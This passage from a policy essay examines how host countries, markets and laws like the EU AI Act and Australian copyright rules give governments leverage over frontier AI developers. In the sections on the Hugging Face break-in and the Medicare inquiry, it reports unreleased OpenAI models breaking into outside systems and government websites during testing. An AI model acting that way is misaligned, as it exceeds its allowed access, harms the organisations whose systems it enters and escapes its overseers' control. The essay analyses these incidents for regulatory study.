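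Even in mining and oil, some companies protected themselves. Chile nationalized the copper mines of two American companies in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside Chile and got almost full compensation, while Anaconda had no domestic allies and got nothing. In Canada, oil companies defeated the government's National Energy Program by bringing in the US government, moving their rigs out of the country, and canceling new investments.

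The evidence from manufacturing is even less favorable to Vernon. Eden and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Stephen Kobrin that found no general shift of power toward hosts, particularly in high technology. Factories tend to be smaller and easier to move than mines, and a host that wants the company's next product has a reason to treat it well. In Mexico, the government's power over foreign carmakers was greatest when they first arrived, because they wanted to sell to Mexicans. The carmakers gained power as they became tied to local suppliers and dealers. This complicates the comparison of hosting and market access, because it suggests that a government may do better by making its demands before companies enter its market than by waiting until their factories open.

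Eden and colleagues keep Vernon's idea that the outcome depends on each side's goals, resources and limits, but drop the assumption that power always moves toward the host. They describe a series of bargains over many policies, in which the company may win some and lose others. This fits AI regulation better than a single contest over who owns the asset, because a host might lose an argument about copyright and later win one about incident reports.

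A data center is partly fixed in place, like a mine, and partly movable, like the machinery in a factory. By Epoch AI's figures, about a third of its cost is in buildings, land, power equipment and cooling, which stay where they are. The other two-thirds is in hardware that could be flown elsewhere if the host allowed it to leave and another building had power for it. The host also can't run the business alone, as it might run a copper mine, because it would lack the developer's next model.

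Vernon's theory therefore seems about half right for data centers. A host probably gains power over the developer when the site opens, because capacity is slow to replace. The host is much less likely to keep increasing its demands for decades, as some oil-producing countries did, because it needs a steady supply of new hardware and models.

### Contracts and treaties

A developer that knows Vernon's argument, or whose lawyers do, will ask for protection before it invests. A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI and data center development* describes companies using contract terms to manage regulatory risk in data-center projects. A contract with a government can promise that the rules for the site won't change for a set period, or that the government will pay the cost if they do.

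Investment treaties can also protect the developer. Many forbid a government to take a foreign investor's property without compensation, and let the investor bring a claim before an international tribunal instead of a local court. If the developer could rely on a tribunal to award it the full $5 billion, the small host's threat would give it no leverage, because the host would have to repay the developer's loss.

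In practice, the protection is weaker. A case can take years, during which the developer is short of computing, and a government may resist paying. Some pairs of countries have no such arrangement. The free-trade agreement between Australia and the United States, for example, gives investors no automatic right to arbitration. Treaties also tend to leave governments room for ordinary regulation in the public interest. A safety rule that applies to every data center would be fairly hard to challenge, but it would be much easier to challenge a government that cut the power to one company's site to force a concession.

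This is another reason for a host to put its safety demands in the original contract. It can then suspend the site for a breach without breaking its own promises. If it adds a demand later, the developer could call it a change of terms and ask for compensation. But the host has the least bargaining power before construction, when it has to negotiate these terms. In the model, it can insist on incident reports that cost the developer a few hundred million dollars a year, but not on a duty that would hold back every new AI model.

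On Vernon's account, a host gains power over time, but Egan suggests it may lose power. She told Walker that if Canada moved first and offered developers better conditions, all of Australia's leverage to ask for things in return would "dissipate".

The bargaining power Australia gets from hosting depends on whether the data centers are already running. Before construction, Australia can demand no more than its advantage over the next best site is worth to the developer. If that advantage is worth $3.5 billion and Canada, the next best site, then matches Australia's terms, the advantage disappears. The Strategist's *Capturing the data centre gold rush is a strategic imperative for Australia* (2026) similarly warns that Australia shouldn't overplay its hand. But if a developer already had 3 gigawatts running in Australia, a Canadian offer would be of little use to it until the Canadian site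 had power.

Being first therefore helps a host only if a developer commits to building there. If a country announces good conditions but its rivals catch up while it spends two years negotiating its demands, it gains nothing from having moved first. Egan accepts this and also thinks a host can ask for more as it accumulates computing capacity. Her argument is compatible with a modest version of Vernon's, in which the host asks for little at first, builds quickly, and later uses its stronger position to enforce the terms the developer has accepted.

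### When the chips wear out

A copper mine can stay valuable for generations after one large investment, but a data center needs most of its investment again every few years to replace its chips. New chips cost $30 billion a gigawatt, about twice what everything else on the site cost to build.

Using the same lifetimes as before, and assuming that value falls by the same amount each year, the capital at stake in one gigawatt changes like this:

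| Age of the site | Hardware | Building, power and cooling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | $30bn | $14bn | $44bn |
| 2 years | $15bn | $12bn | $27bn |
| 4 years, before new chips | $0 | $10bn | $10bn |
| 4 years, after new chips | $30bn | $10bn | $40bn |

The chips a host country can hold as leverage are worth the most just after they arrive and the least just before they are due for replacement. The owner can then let the old machines run down and send the next $30 billion of chips to another country. It can also plan the move years ahead, so that the new site is ready when the old chips are finished and the developer loses hardly any service.

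Replacing the chips reopens the bargain, but on better terms for the host than the first time. The old site has a building and, more importantly, a working power connection. Leaving after four years would mean abandoning about $10 billion of useful equipment, compared with nothing before construction. If power is still scarce, the connection could be worth much more than its accounting value. A host could charge for this advantage, although it shrinks with each replacement. The building and equipment would be worth about $6.5 billion after eight years and less than $3 billion after twelve.

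A large campus opens in phases, so its chips probably won't all need replacing at once. Some will be new while others are near the end of their use, and the developer will always be deciding whether to renew part of the site. If the host used one building to force concessions, that would soon affect the developer's decision about the next. This restrains the host much as the promise of new technology restrained the governments in Eden and colleagues' factory cases. A duty to report accidents might survive several rounds of new chips, because moving costs more than reporting, but a demand that keeps the developer's best model off the market might not survive the first round.

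## Which models each kind of rule can reach

Bargaining power helps a government only if it also has a rule that covers the model. A country that hosts data centers might be able to cover more models even when its bargaining position is weak, because it has authority over every machine in its territory, including one running a model that nobody in the country can buy.

The table compares four cases from the point of view of a single state.

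| What the developer does | Rule on sales, such as the AI Act | Rule on data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Trains and sells the model in the state | Applies | Applies |
| Trains it in the state, sells it only abroad | Doesn't apply, unless perhaps staff use it in the state | Applies |
| Trains it abroad, sells it in the state | Applies | Applies only if the developer also runs it on local machines |
| Trains it abroad, uses it only inside the company | Disputed | Applies only if the developer runs it on local machines |

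Finished models rarely stay in the second row for long, because developers want to sell almost everywhere. But no model is on sale anywhere while its developer is still training and testing it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. During such a period, a host can enforce its conditions as usual, while the EU has to rely on some of the least settled parts of the AI Act.

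### Before a model goes on sale

Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. The text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman still requires the developer to obey other EU laws during this work. Testing in real-world conditions isn't exempt, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #3* (2024). Pistillo finds it unclear whether the exclusion covers everything from the first experiments to the last round of fine-tuning or only part of that process.

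Under Article 52 of the Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10²⁵-operation threshold, or of learning that it will. A developer planning months of training on a cluster like OpenAI's in Abilene would know in advance that its model would meet the threshold, so the notice could be due before training began.

According to the European Commission, if a developer argues that its model carries no systemic risk and the Commission disagrees, the stricter duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A model could meet the threshold during training.

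This is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Read literally, the definition could mean there is nothing to notify until launch. The European Commission avoids this result by requiring notice of systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". That works well for a developer planning a European launch, but one that hasn't decided where to sell has an excuse to wait. The Commission can designate an unreported model itself, but it has to find out about the model first. Its reading of the Act isn't binding either, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

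The Code of Practice goes further. Pistillo quotes its commitments to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market. Signatories also promise to continue developing or using a model only if those risks are acceptable, and they must tell the AI Office how they have used it to build, oversee or test other models. These commitments would cover much of what a safety-minded host might ask for, but the Code is voluntary.

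There is therefore little room for legal dispute once a developer sells a model in the EU, and the early notice requirement is fairly secure for a model with a planned European launch. Lawyers can still dispute how many of the other duties apply before launch, and whether a developer that has signed nothing must follow them then.

### Models that stay inside the developer

A developer may keep its best model for its own staff, perhaps to write code or help design the next model. Pistillo, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, considers it an open question whether the Act covers such a model, but leans toward thinking it usually does if the model is used in the EU.

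His argument starts from the difference between models and systems. The Act applies to an AI system, meaning a model together with the software that makes it useful, once the provider puts it into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". For a general-purpose model, the Act mentions only placing on the market. But recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market if the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. If a developer gives its engineers in Paris an in-house coding agent, the duties on models should apply to the model inside the agent.

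Recital 97 makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so almost no frontier model would qualify.

The argument depends heavily on a recital, which isn't binding by itself. Geography is a bigger problem. If the engineers are all in San Francisco and the machines are in Texas, it is hard to see any use "in the Union". Pistillo points to another clause, which covers foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, and suggests that it could apply if the company shared the agent's research results with European staff. A developer that wanted to stay outside the Act could easily keep both the agent and its results from its European staff.

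Article 2 also exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer might claim this exemption for a model that does AI research. Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrow, because the Act treats research aimed at products separately. He borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Scaling up production counts as product research. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not a model that improves the company's next product.

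The analogy isn't perfect, as he admits. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific project, and the EU's data protection law counts even privately funded technological development as scientific research. But his narrow reading fits the word "sole" much better than one that exempts a general coding agent.

A host country can require a report on any model above a certain size that runs in data centers on its territory, even if no one ever sells the model.

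This advantage comes partly from how the EU wrote its law. California's Senate Bill 53, which Pistillo cites, expressly requires large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Australia's planned safety duties would also cover every stage of development. A market rule can do the same if it makes a company's right to sell one model depend on how it handles all the others. Such a rule would cover a secret model in Texas, which a rule on Emirati data centers could not reach.

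### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models under test shows how much depends on a model's commercial status. The AI Act's duties on the developer would have differed as follows:

| Status of the model in July 2026 | Main duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| On the EU market since before August 2025 | Full compliance not due until August 2027 |
| On the EU market since August 2025 or later | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents |
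| Unreleased, with a European launch planned | Notify the Commission if the model has met or will meet the threshold; other duties disputed |
| Unreleased, with no plan to sell it in the EU | Probably none, unless staff used it in the EU |

The second row is the best case for a market rule, since a developer can't claim that a model already on sale is only a research project. OpenAI could still have argued that a break-in at an American company was not a systemic risk at EU level. That would have been a fairly weak argument, because developers in Europe use Hugging Face too.

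OpenAI's obvious defense for an unreleased model would have been the exclusion for testing. A regulator could reply that the test became a real-world one when the models reached another company's systems. But a court might well decide that the exception for real-world testing was meant for planned trials outside the laboratory, not accidents.

OpenAI had also signed the Code, which would have covered risk assessment before release. But the European Commission had said that until its power to fine providers began in August 2026, it would treat signatories that hadn't fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. So the market rule put some duties on OpenAI in July, depending on the model, but the Commission could not yet penalize a breach. The Commission later questioned OpenAI about safety incidents, which suggests that selling in Europe exposes a developer to scrutiny of its laboratory,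 though only afterward.

If the test had run in Abu Dhabi, the Emirates could have required the operator to cut the test machines off from the internet, keep records of their traffic and report any escape within hours. Officials could have inspected the site the next day or ordered it to shut down. These powers would not have depended on where OpenAI sold the model.

These rules would have covered the test only if the Emirates had adopted them before it began and OpenAI had chosen to run it in Abu Dhabi. A safety test generally needs much less capacity than a large training run, so a developer that disliked the rules could easily run its riskiest experiments in another country, where the rules wouldn't apply.

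The country where the victim's servers are located could also apply its own hacking laws, no matter who hosted the attacking machines. But those laws mostly punish a break-in after it happens, while a host can try to stop one at the source.

### Copyright and the place of training

Copyright law normally works more like a hosting rule, because the law of the country where a developer copies works to train a model determines whether the copying is allowed. EU law generally allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rights holder has opted out. Recital 106 of the AI Act is intended to extend the duty to respect those opt-outs to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trains the model, so that developers gain no advantage by training in a country with weaker rules.

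Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, argues that the recital can't do this. He uses an example from the legal scholar Alexander Peukert, in which a company does all its copying and training in Japan and then offers the model in Europe. A European author sues because the company ignored her opt-out. A European court might not be able to hear the case, and if it did, it would have to judge the training under Japanese law, which probably allowed it. Selling the model in Europe later would not make the earlier copying an infringement.

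The binding text, Article 53, requires only a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which doesn't cover copying in Japan. Quintais therefore thinks the recital adds a rule that the article doesn't contain. Meta and Google supported the project that published his paper, and both would benefit if he is right, though he says he worked independently.

Giuseppe Abbamonte defends the recital as a condition for entering the EU market that the EU can set for both foreign and European developers. Eleonora Rosati argues that the copying is essential to a product the developer then offers in Europe, which connects the whole process to the EU. Quintais answers that EU law treats copying works and offering a finished model as separate acts.

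Abbamonte's defense is the better one because it doesn't need to treat the copying in Japan as an infringement. The EU has adopted a law that bars certain goods produced on recently deforested land abroad from its market, and it could similarly bar models trained on opted-out works, but it would need to say so in a binding article. The objection is therefore strong against the Act as written, but much weaker as a claim about what a market regulator could do.

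Peukert proposes a compromise in which the duty would apply if the developer collected the works from servers in the EU. Quintais doubts this would be practical, since websites often keep copies on servers around the world to load faster. In an earlier Wolters Kluwer blog post, *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, he was more willing to apply EU law to web scraping with a clear connection to EU territory. He also identified a gap that would remain on any reading, because the Act's copyright duties don't bind organizations such as Common Crawl, which gather web pages for others to use but don't provide models.

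If the recital is upheld, a breach would lead to a fine under the AI Act, not damages for the author, but the rule would still remove one reason to train abroad. A host country with strict copyright law has clear authority over copying in its territory, but that law gives developers a reason to train in Japan instead, a problem Australia already faces.

### Regulating through compute providers

A host country that wants to know which models companies are training on its soil could get the information from whoever runs the machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving compute providers, mainly the large cloud companies, a formal role in regulating AI. Janet Egan, who now argues for Australian hosting, was a coauthor.

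One proposal would require compute providers to secure the models in their data centers, keep records of who used large amounts of computing, verify customers' identities and activities, and in some cases cut off customers that broke the rules. Banks already do something similar by checking their customers and blocking suspicious payments. The duties would also apply to developers that own their data centers, so that they couldn't avoid the rules by hosting their own models.

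A cloud company already collects billing records and basic technical data about its machines. Heim and colleagues thought this was probably enough to tell whether a customer was training a large model or running a finished one, and to estimate how much computing the job had used. These records wouldn't show what data the customer was training on or whether it had run a particular safety test. To check either, the cloud company would need access to the customer's code and data, or new technology that could verify this without revealing secrets.

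A host country could therefore require operators to report every training run above 10²⁵ operations, including runs for models that nobody plans to sell. This would fill the gap in the EU's notification duty, at least for training in that country. But the host would not learn from these reports that a customer was about to run a dangerous test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

The proposal built partly on an executive order by President Biden, under which cloud companies were to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted the US government to extend the records to domestic customers and add verification and enforcement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any of that had happened. The EU's AI Act instead puts its duties for general-purpose models on the model's provider rather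 than the company that rents out the machines.

American export policy still includes part of the idea. The chip-licensing rule of November 2026 gives operators a reason to check how much computing they supply to Chinese companies, but it doesn't require anyone to test a model or report an accident.

Heim and colleagues thought their scheme would work only if many countries adopted it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with less oversight. A single host country would run much less of this risk if it required operators to report how much computing a developer used than if its regulator could order them to stop a training run.

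## What happened when states used either kind of leverage

These cases can show what a government got and how long it took, but they rarely show how much its market or the data centers it hosted contributed to the result. A fair test would compare the same demand made by two countries with equally large markets, only one of which hosted the developer's data centers, and no such pair exists. The real disputes involve different companies, demands and years, and developers' quiet concessions go unreported.

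### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing kept young children from using it. OpenAI risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, if it ignored the order. The company switched ChatGPT off in Italy almost at once.

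The Garante set out its terms in April. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to its use in training, let them have false statements about them corrected or erased, and ask users their age. Its legal basis for training had to be people's consent or its own "legitimate interest", instead of a contract that most people in the data had never signed. OpenAI met enough of these terms for the service to return on 28 April.

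The complaint about training could have become very expensive for OpenAI, because a ruling that it had trained its models unlawfully might have forced it to delete data or retrain. The Garante instead settled for a new legal justification for the training and a form that people could use to object.

In December 2024 the Garante also fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI called this nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, which implies sales of less than €1 million. Lost Italian sales therefore can't explain why OpenAI complied in 2023. A better explanation is that OpenAI was protecting its access to the whole EU, where the same law applied and other national authorities were starting to ask about ChatGPT and soon formed a joint task force. The episode is therefore evidence of the EU market's leverage more than Italy's.

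The block led to changes in four weeks. The fine took almost 21 months to impose, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026.

Blocking doesn't always work. In January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, similar questions about personal data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante ordered a block, but it had much less leverage than it had over OpenAI, because DeepSeek had no European business as large as OpenAI's to protect.

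### Meta's decision to leave Europe out

In June 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta for the whole EU, asked the company to delay training its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta agreed, and a month later it said it would withhold its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, from the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment.

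When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September, the license for the multimodal versions excluded people living in the EU and companies based there, though they could still use products that other firms had built with the models. Meta had planned to offer the same models in Britain, whose data protection law is almost identical, so it apparently objected to how EU regulators applied the law.

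The Irish regulator got Meta to delay training on the posts by almost a year, give clearer notices and make it easier for users to object. Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 with the same exclusion for the EU, and began training on the posts in May.

Meta gave these models away, so it lost little direct revenue by withholding them, and it kept selling advertising to its European users. A developer that relies on subscriptions would lose far more by leaving, so the episode is weak evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic would abandon Europe. It does show that regulators have little leverage over a product that earns almost nothing in their market, even when the market is large and the company earns billions from its other products.

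### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Malaysia's regulator had already sent formal notices to X and xAI, and thought their responses relied too heavily on users to report abuse.

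On 14 January, X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, and would block users from generating images of real people in such clothes wherever this was illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after 12 days, once its regulator was satisfied with the safeguards. Indonesia restored access conditionally on 1 February, after 22 days. X had sent a letter listing the steps it would take, and the ministry said it would block Grok again if the company broke its promises.

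It's hard to know how much credit Indonesia and Malaysia deserve for X's changes. Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general announced one on the day X changed its policy, and the European Commission had ordered X to preserve documents about Grok. X might well have made the same changes without the blocks. But the two governments got the company to deal with them directly. Neither needed to host xAI's computers to do so, and Malaysia's data centers played no visible part.

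These blocks suggest that Egan is too pessimistic about countries with small markets, at least when a demand costs little to meet. In the invented example, a developer that cares only about money would install a $5 million filter for one region to keep the $60 million a year it receives from the small host's customers. The changes to ChatGPT and Grok were mostly notices, forms, filters and age checks. None of these governments made the developer retrain a model, delay the next one or let officials into its laboratory.

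xAI also had reasons of its own to stop its product from making such images. A government that wants something the company doesn't want, such as reports on its internal models, can't expect a 12-day block to be enough.

### How Washington answered EU enforcement

The European Commission regulates a much larger market, but its fines on American technology companies have drawn retaliation from the US government. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, its law on harmful content and advertising online. Within two weeks, the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets, including the French AI developer Mistral. The State Department then barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, and the others worked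 for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

Soares reports that the Commission nonetheless announced its €890 million fine on Google in July 2026, and that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. The Commission then used its new powers under the AI Act to question OpenAI and Anthropic.

American threats haven't stopped EU enforcement, but they may have softened it. The fine on Google was well under 1% of its parent company's yearly revenue, while the Digital Markets Act allows up to 10%. But regulators often impose less than the maximum for ordinary legal reasons, so the size of the fine doesn't show what the Commission would have done without the threats.

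The November 2026 midterm elections improved the EU's prospects somewhat. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centers, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw a chance to discuss global AI rules with Congress but said it would take time. Henna Virkkunen is pursuing the same goal through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

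The new Congress can hold hearings on retaliation and make it politically damaging. But the president still controls visas and has wide powers over trade, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. A regulator that fines an American developer in early 2027 therefore faces a risk of retaliation not much lower than in the summer.

### Australian copyright law as a condition on training

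No host government seems to have cut off a frontier developer's data center over how the company trains or tests its models. The closest thing to a confrontation over hosting is in Australia, where an existing copyright rule has kept developers from training models.

A developer that copies books, songs or articles in an Australian data center to train a model generally needs the rights holder's permission. As Egan and Walker discuss, this applies to works from any country. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, raised the idea of an exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections of works). The government rejected it two months later, according to The National Law Review's *Copyright Act in Australia Won’t Permit Free use of Copyright Works* (2025).

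Anthropic and OpenAI both responded by making training in Australia conditional on a change in copyright rules. Mondaq's *The Copyright Stalemate Deepens As Albanese Centralises AI Policy* describes a Treasury briefing on Anthropic's plan to invest US$15 billion and secure 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, which would have made Australia its second-largest training base after the United States. Anthropic told the government that the investment was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings." Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* reports that OpenAI's Ann O'Leary said the company wasn't ready to discuss local training without a solution to the "gating problem" of copyright. Australia's deputy prime minister denied that this was an ultimatum.

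The state in this dispute has a rule and the developers have the threat, which is to take their money elsewhere.

### Why developers won't buy licenses

Companies planning to spend billions on data centers could presumably afford to pay some authors for licenses. Egan says they refuse because buying licenses in Australia could hurt them in American courts.

Developers that train in the United States rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts ask, among other things, whether the copying turns the work into something new and whether it harms the market for the original, which can include a market for licenses. Egan thinks developers are doing well on the first question but are vulnerable on the second. If they pay for training licenses in Australia, authors in the United States can point to those payments as proof that a market exists and that unpaid training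 is destroying it. A developer that lost this argument could owe damages for all its past training.

The fear is reasonable, but the law is less clear than Egan suggests. In June 2025 two federal judges in California, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, refused to count lost fees for training licenses as harm. On their reasoning, an Australian license would make little difference. The US Copyright Office had argued a month earlier that such losses should count, and higher courts could still agree with it. Developers have also bought some content, in deals with companies such as HarperCollins and the Associated Press, but they can argue that they were paying for access to paywalled material, not for the right to train.

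According to the Treasury briefing, Anthropic said it could negotiate with large rights holders, but that a "long tail" of small ones were hard to find and buy rights from. Yet APRA AMCOS, which licenses music for many songwriters at once, says no major AI platform has asked it for a license in four years, according to International Business Times UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). If the long tail were the only obstacle, developers would probably have started with organizations like this one. The lack of requests fits Egan's explanation better, though it also fits a simple wish not to pay.

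Walker raises the more cynical possibility that Anthropic cares less about training in Australia than about using the country to improve its position in the American litigation. Egan concedes that she hasn't seen anyone estimate how much the developers stand to lose, but she thinks they care less about the price than about the word "license", and would pay into a fund for artists if the payments weren't made under copyright law.

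### The training permit

Good Ancestors, an Australian policy nonprofit, has designed a scheme around that distinction. Its chief executive explained the scheme in *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (The Strategist, June 2026).

A developer would buy a permit to train in Australia, and the fee would go into the government's general budget. The developer would have to let Australian rights holders opt out, meet the government's expectations for data centers, and accept "other conditions of national interest." In return, it would be safe from copyright claims over its training and get official help connecting its data center to power. The permit wouldn't allow it to break through paywalls, so publishers could still sell access to protected collections.

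A separate public fund, modeled on Australia's Public Lending Right, would pay creators. Under that scheme, the government compensates authors and publishers for sales lost to library lending. The developer's fee and the creators' payments would have no legal connection, so no one would be buying or selling a license.

The proposals differ in who pays and who has to act:

| Arrangement | What the developer pays | Who has to act first | Would it help create a license market? |
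|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | Whatever each rights holder agrees to | The developer must ask | Yes |
| Permit and separate fund | A fee to the government | The creator must opt out | Designed not to |
| Government option with central payment | A central body or royalty-collecting groups | The creator must opt out | Probably |
| Government option with minimum deals | A set number of rights holders | The creator must opt out | Probably |

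The last two rows come from confidential government slides that David Pocock, an independent senator, made public in September. Michaelia Cash, the opposition's spokesperson on legal affairs, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on." That description is fair from a creator's point of view, because creators who do nothing would lose the right to refuse. This is also a problem for the permit, even though Good Ancestors presents the scheme as the opposite of an exception.

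The Copyright Agency, which collects fees for Australian writers and publishers, rejected a similar idea, a government-run "creatives fund". Its chief executive said payments would then depend on the priorities of future governments and the generosity of technology companies. A permit holder might answer that most small creators get nothing now because developers train abroad. But a creator who opted out of the Australian scheme would still have no control over training in Texas.

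The permit's open-ended list of conditions is its most useful part for a government interested in safety. Egan sees the permit as a way to get concessions that developers would give to one country in exchange for a safe place to train, but wouldn't offer to everyone. Australia could make it conditional on incident reports or testing. The permit might also strengthen Australia's weak bargaining position before construction by giving it something to offer developers besides land and electricity. But Japan already allows training on copyrighted works, so Australia couldn't demand much more than its other advantages over Japan are worth to developers.

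### Where the dispute stood in December 2026

Prime Minister Albanese had seemed to settle the matter in July. He said no company should use Australian work to train AI "without the artist's control," according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). The slides show that officials were testing opt-outs two months later. The government says it is still consulting and that creators will have control and payment.

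Anthropic has also changed its position. In its September submission to a parliamentary inquiry, it accepted that broad exceptions had little support and asked instead for a "narrow form of conditional approval," which is close to the permit. It was open to conditions that supported Australian artists, according to The Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI call for Australia to relax ban on training* (2026).

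The inquiry's final report, which Piper Alderman summarized on 2 December, didn't adopt that idea. The committee wants creators to keep control and get paid, with strong penalties for companies that break the rules. It says a company training in Australia should have to negotiate a commercial deal when the rights holder is easy to identify and reach. It also wants developers to have enough certainty to train in the country. If Egan is right about fair use, compulsory deals would create the market developers fear. Pocock dissented and called for no changes to copyright law for three years.

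None of the recommendations changes the law. More than a year after the government first refused an exception, the developers still treat the rule as a bar to training. Anthropic signed a lease in Queensland, reportedly for running models, although Egan, who isn't a lawyer, thinks copyright law could eventually cause trouble for that too. The law lets a computer make temporary copies for technical reasons, but that permission may not cover a chatbot that remembers copyrighted material from one conversation to the next.

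The outcome is roughly what the bargaining arithmetic predicts for a host before construction, since the developers apparently think current copyright law would cost them more than Australia's advantages are worth. But Australia hasn't changed its law for them either, despite the promise of billions of dollars. Britain proposed a similar exception in December 2024 and dropped it in March 2026 after musicians including Paul McCartney and Elton John campaigned against it. In both countries, local artists had more influence than one would expect if the bargaining were only between state and developer.

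Copyright is also an imperfect stand-in for a safety rule. A duty to report accidents wouldn't expose a developer to damages for its past training in the United States, so a host might get a developer to accept one much more easily. But there seems to be no public case of a host getting a commitment on model safety in exchange for a site. When Walker asked Egan what a contract should contain, she pointed to the testing that government institutes already do in Britain and the United States. Britain got developers to cooperate with that testing without hosting large training sites.

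The parliamentary committee's report contains one proposal that depends on hosting. It recommends that Australian agencies get early access to new models from developers that train in Australia. Early access could help the agencies find weaknesses in a model before its public release.

### The Medicare inquiry

Australia got its most detailed answers about a frontier developer's safety problems without blocking a product or refusing a data center. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into a health statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, while reviewing its training after the Hugging Face incident, but didn't email the government until 10 September. The delay made the incident a political scandal, although OpenAI said the model hadn't reached any personal health records.

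Within two weeks of Albanese making the breach public, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to testify before the parliamentary inquiry. He opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Kwon said OpenAI had waited to warn people because it wanted to understand the facts first, but now thought it better to warn them even with partial information.

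The hearing produced a good deal of information, much of it in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*:

- OpenAI's agents had accessed data in at least five Australian federal and state government websites.
- Kwon agreed that the government might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI hadn't reported it.
- A "low double-digit percentage" of OpenAI's computing power now went to making its models behave as intended.

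OpenAI also promised to notify victims immediately, monitor the training of new models more closely, and check its agents' activity back to November 2025. It had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents and was spending over US$500,000 a day to have its models search the records. At that rate, a year of searching would cost more than $180 million, or about 0.3% of the hypothetical developer's $60 billion turnover.

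Most of this work wasn't a concession to Australia. OpenAI had begun its review because of the break-in at an American company, and it would have had to deal with victims in other countries anyway. Australian pressure more clearly led to the apology and the public testimony.

That pressure didn't include an explicit threat to close the market or withhold a site, but OpenAI had a lot to lose. It had Australian customers and a data-center deal in Sydney, and it was asking the same politicians for new copyright rules. The government was also considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. The inquiry does show that a government can use publicity to learn a lot from a company that is embarrassed and wants something from that government. It isn't evidence that a country with no customers and no data centers would have gotten the same answers.

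A committee can only publicize what it knows about. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had looked for unauthorized access to Australian government systems and found none, and the committee had no obvious way to check. Both companies said they would welcome mandatory incident reporting, which suggests that it would burden them little, or at least less than another scandal would.

Five weeks after the hearing, the government announced its planned safety duties and accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by its own agencies. One was to consider creating a new criminal offense. According to Information Age, a company could be guilty if its model did something harmful and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The review also suggested exploring legal protection for companies that report near misses, since a developer that fears prosecution has a reason not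 to report those nobody else has noticed.

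## Small countries with large data-center footprints

Australia's customers, data centers and copyright law all gave OpenAI a reason to apologize in Sydney, so nobody can tell which one mattered. A small country with many data centers should be a clearer test of whether hosting them gives a country leverage. Losing its customers in the Emirates or Norway would barely affect a frontier developer, so market size would poorly explain any concession it made there.

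In the hypothetical example, the small host country won its $1 billion demand only when the developer needed a year to replace the site. The example leaves out how dependent a small country may be. One campus can use a large part of the country's electricity, and the government may also need American chips, models and air defenses.

A small country can't easily force companies to build there. Heyes (2026) points out in *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale* that laws requiring local data storage compel cloud companies to build in large, lucrative markets but may keep them out of smaller ones.

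| Host | Population | In operation | Planned or under construction | Share of national electricity | Main tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
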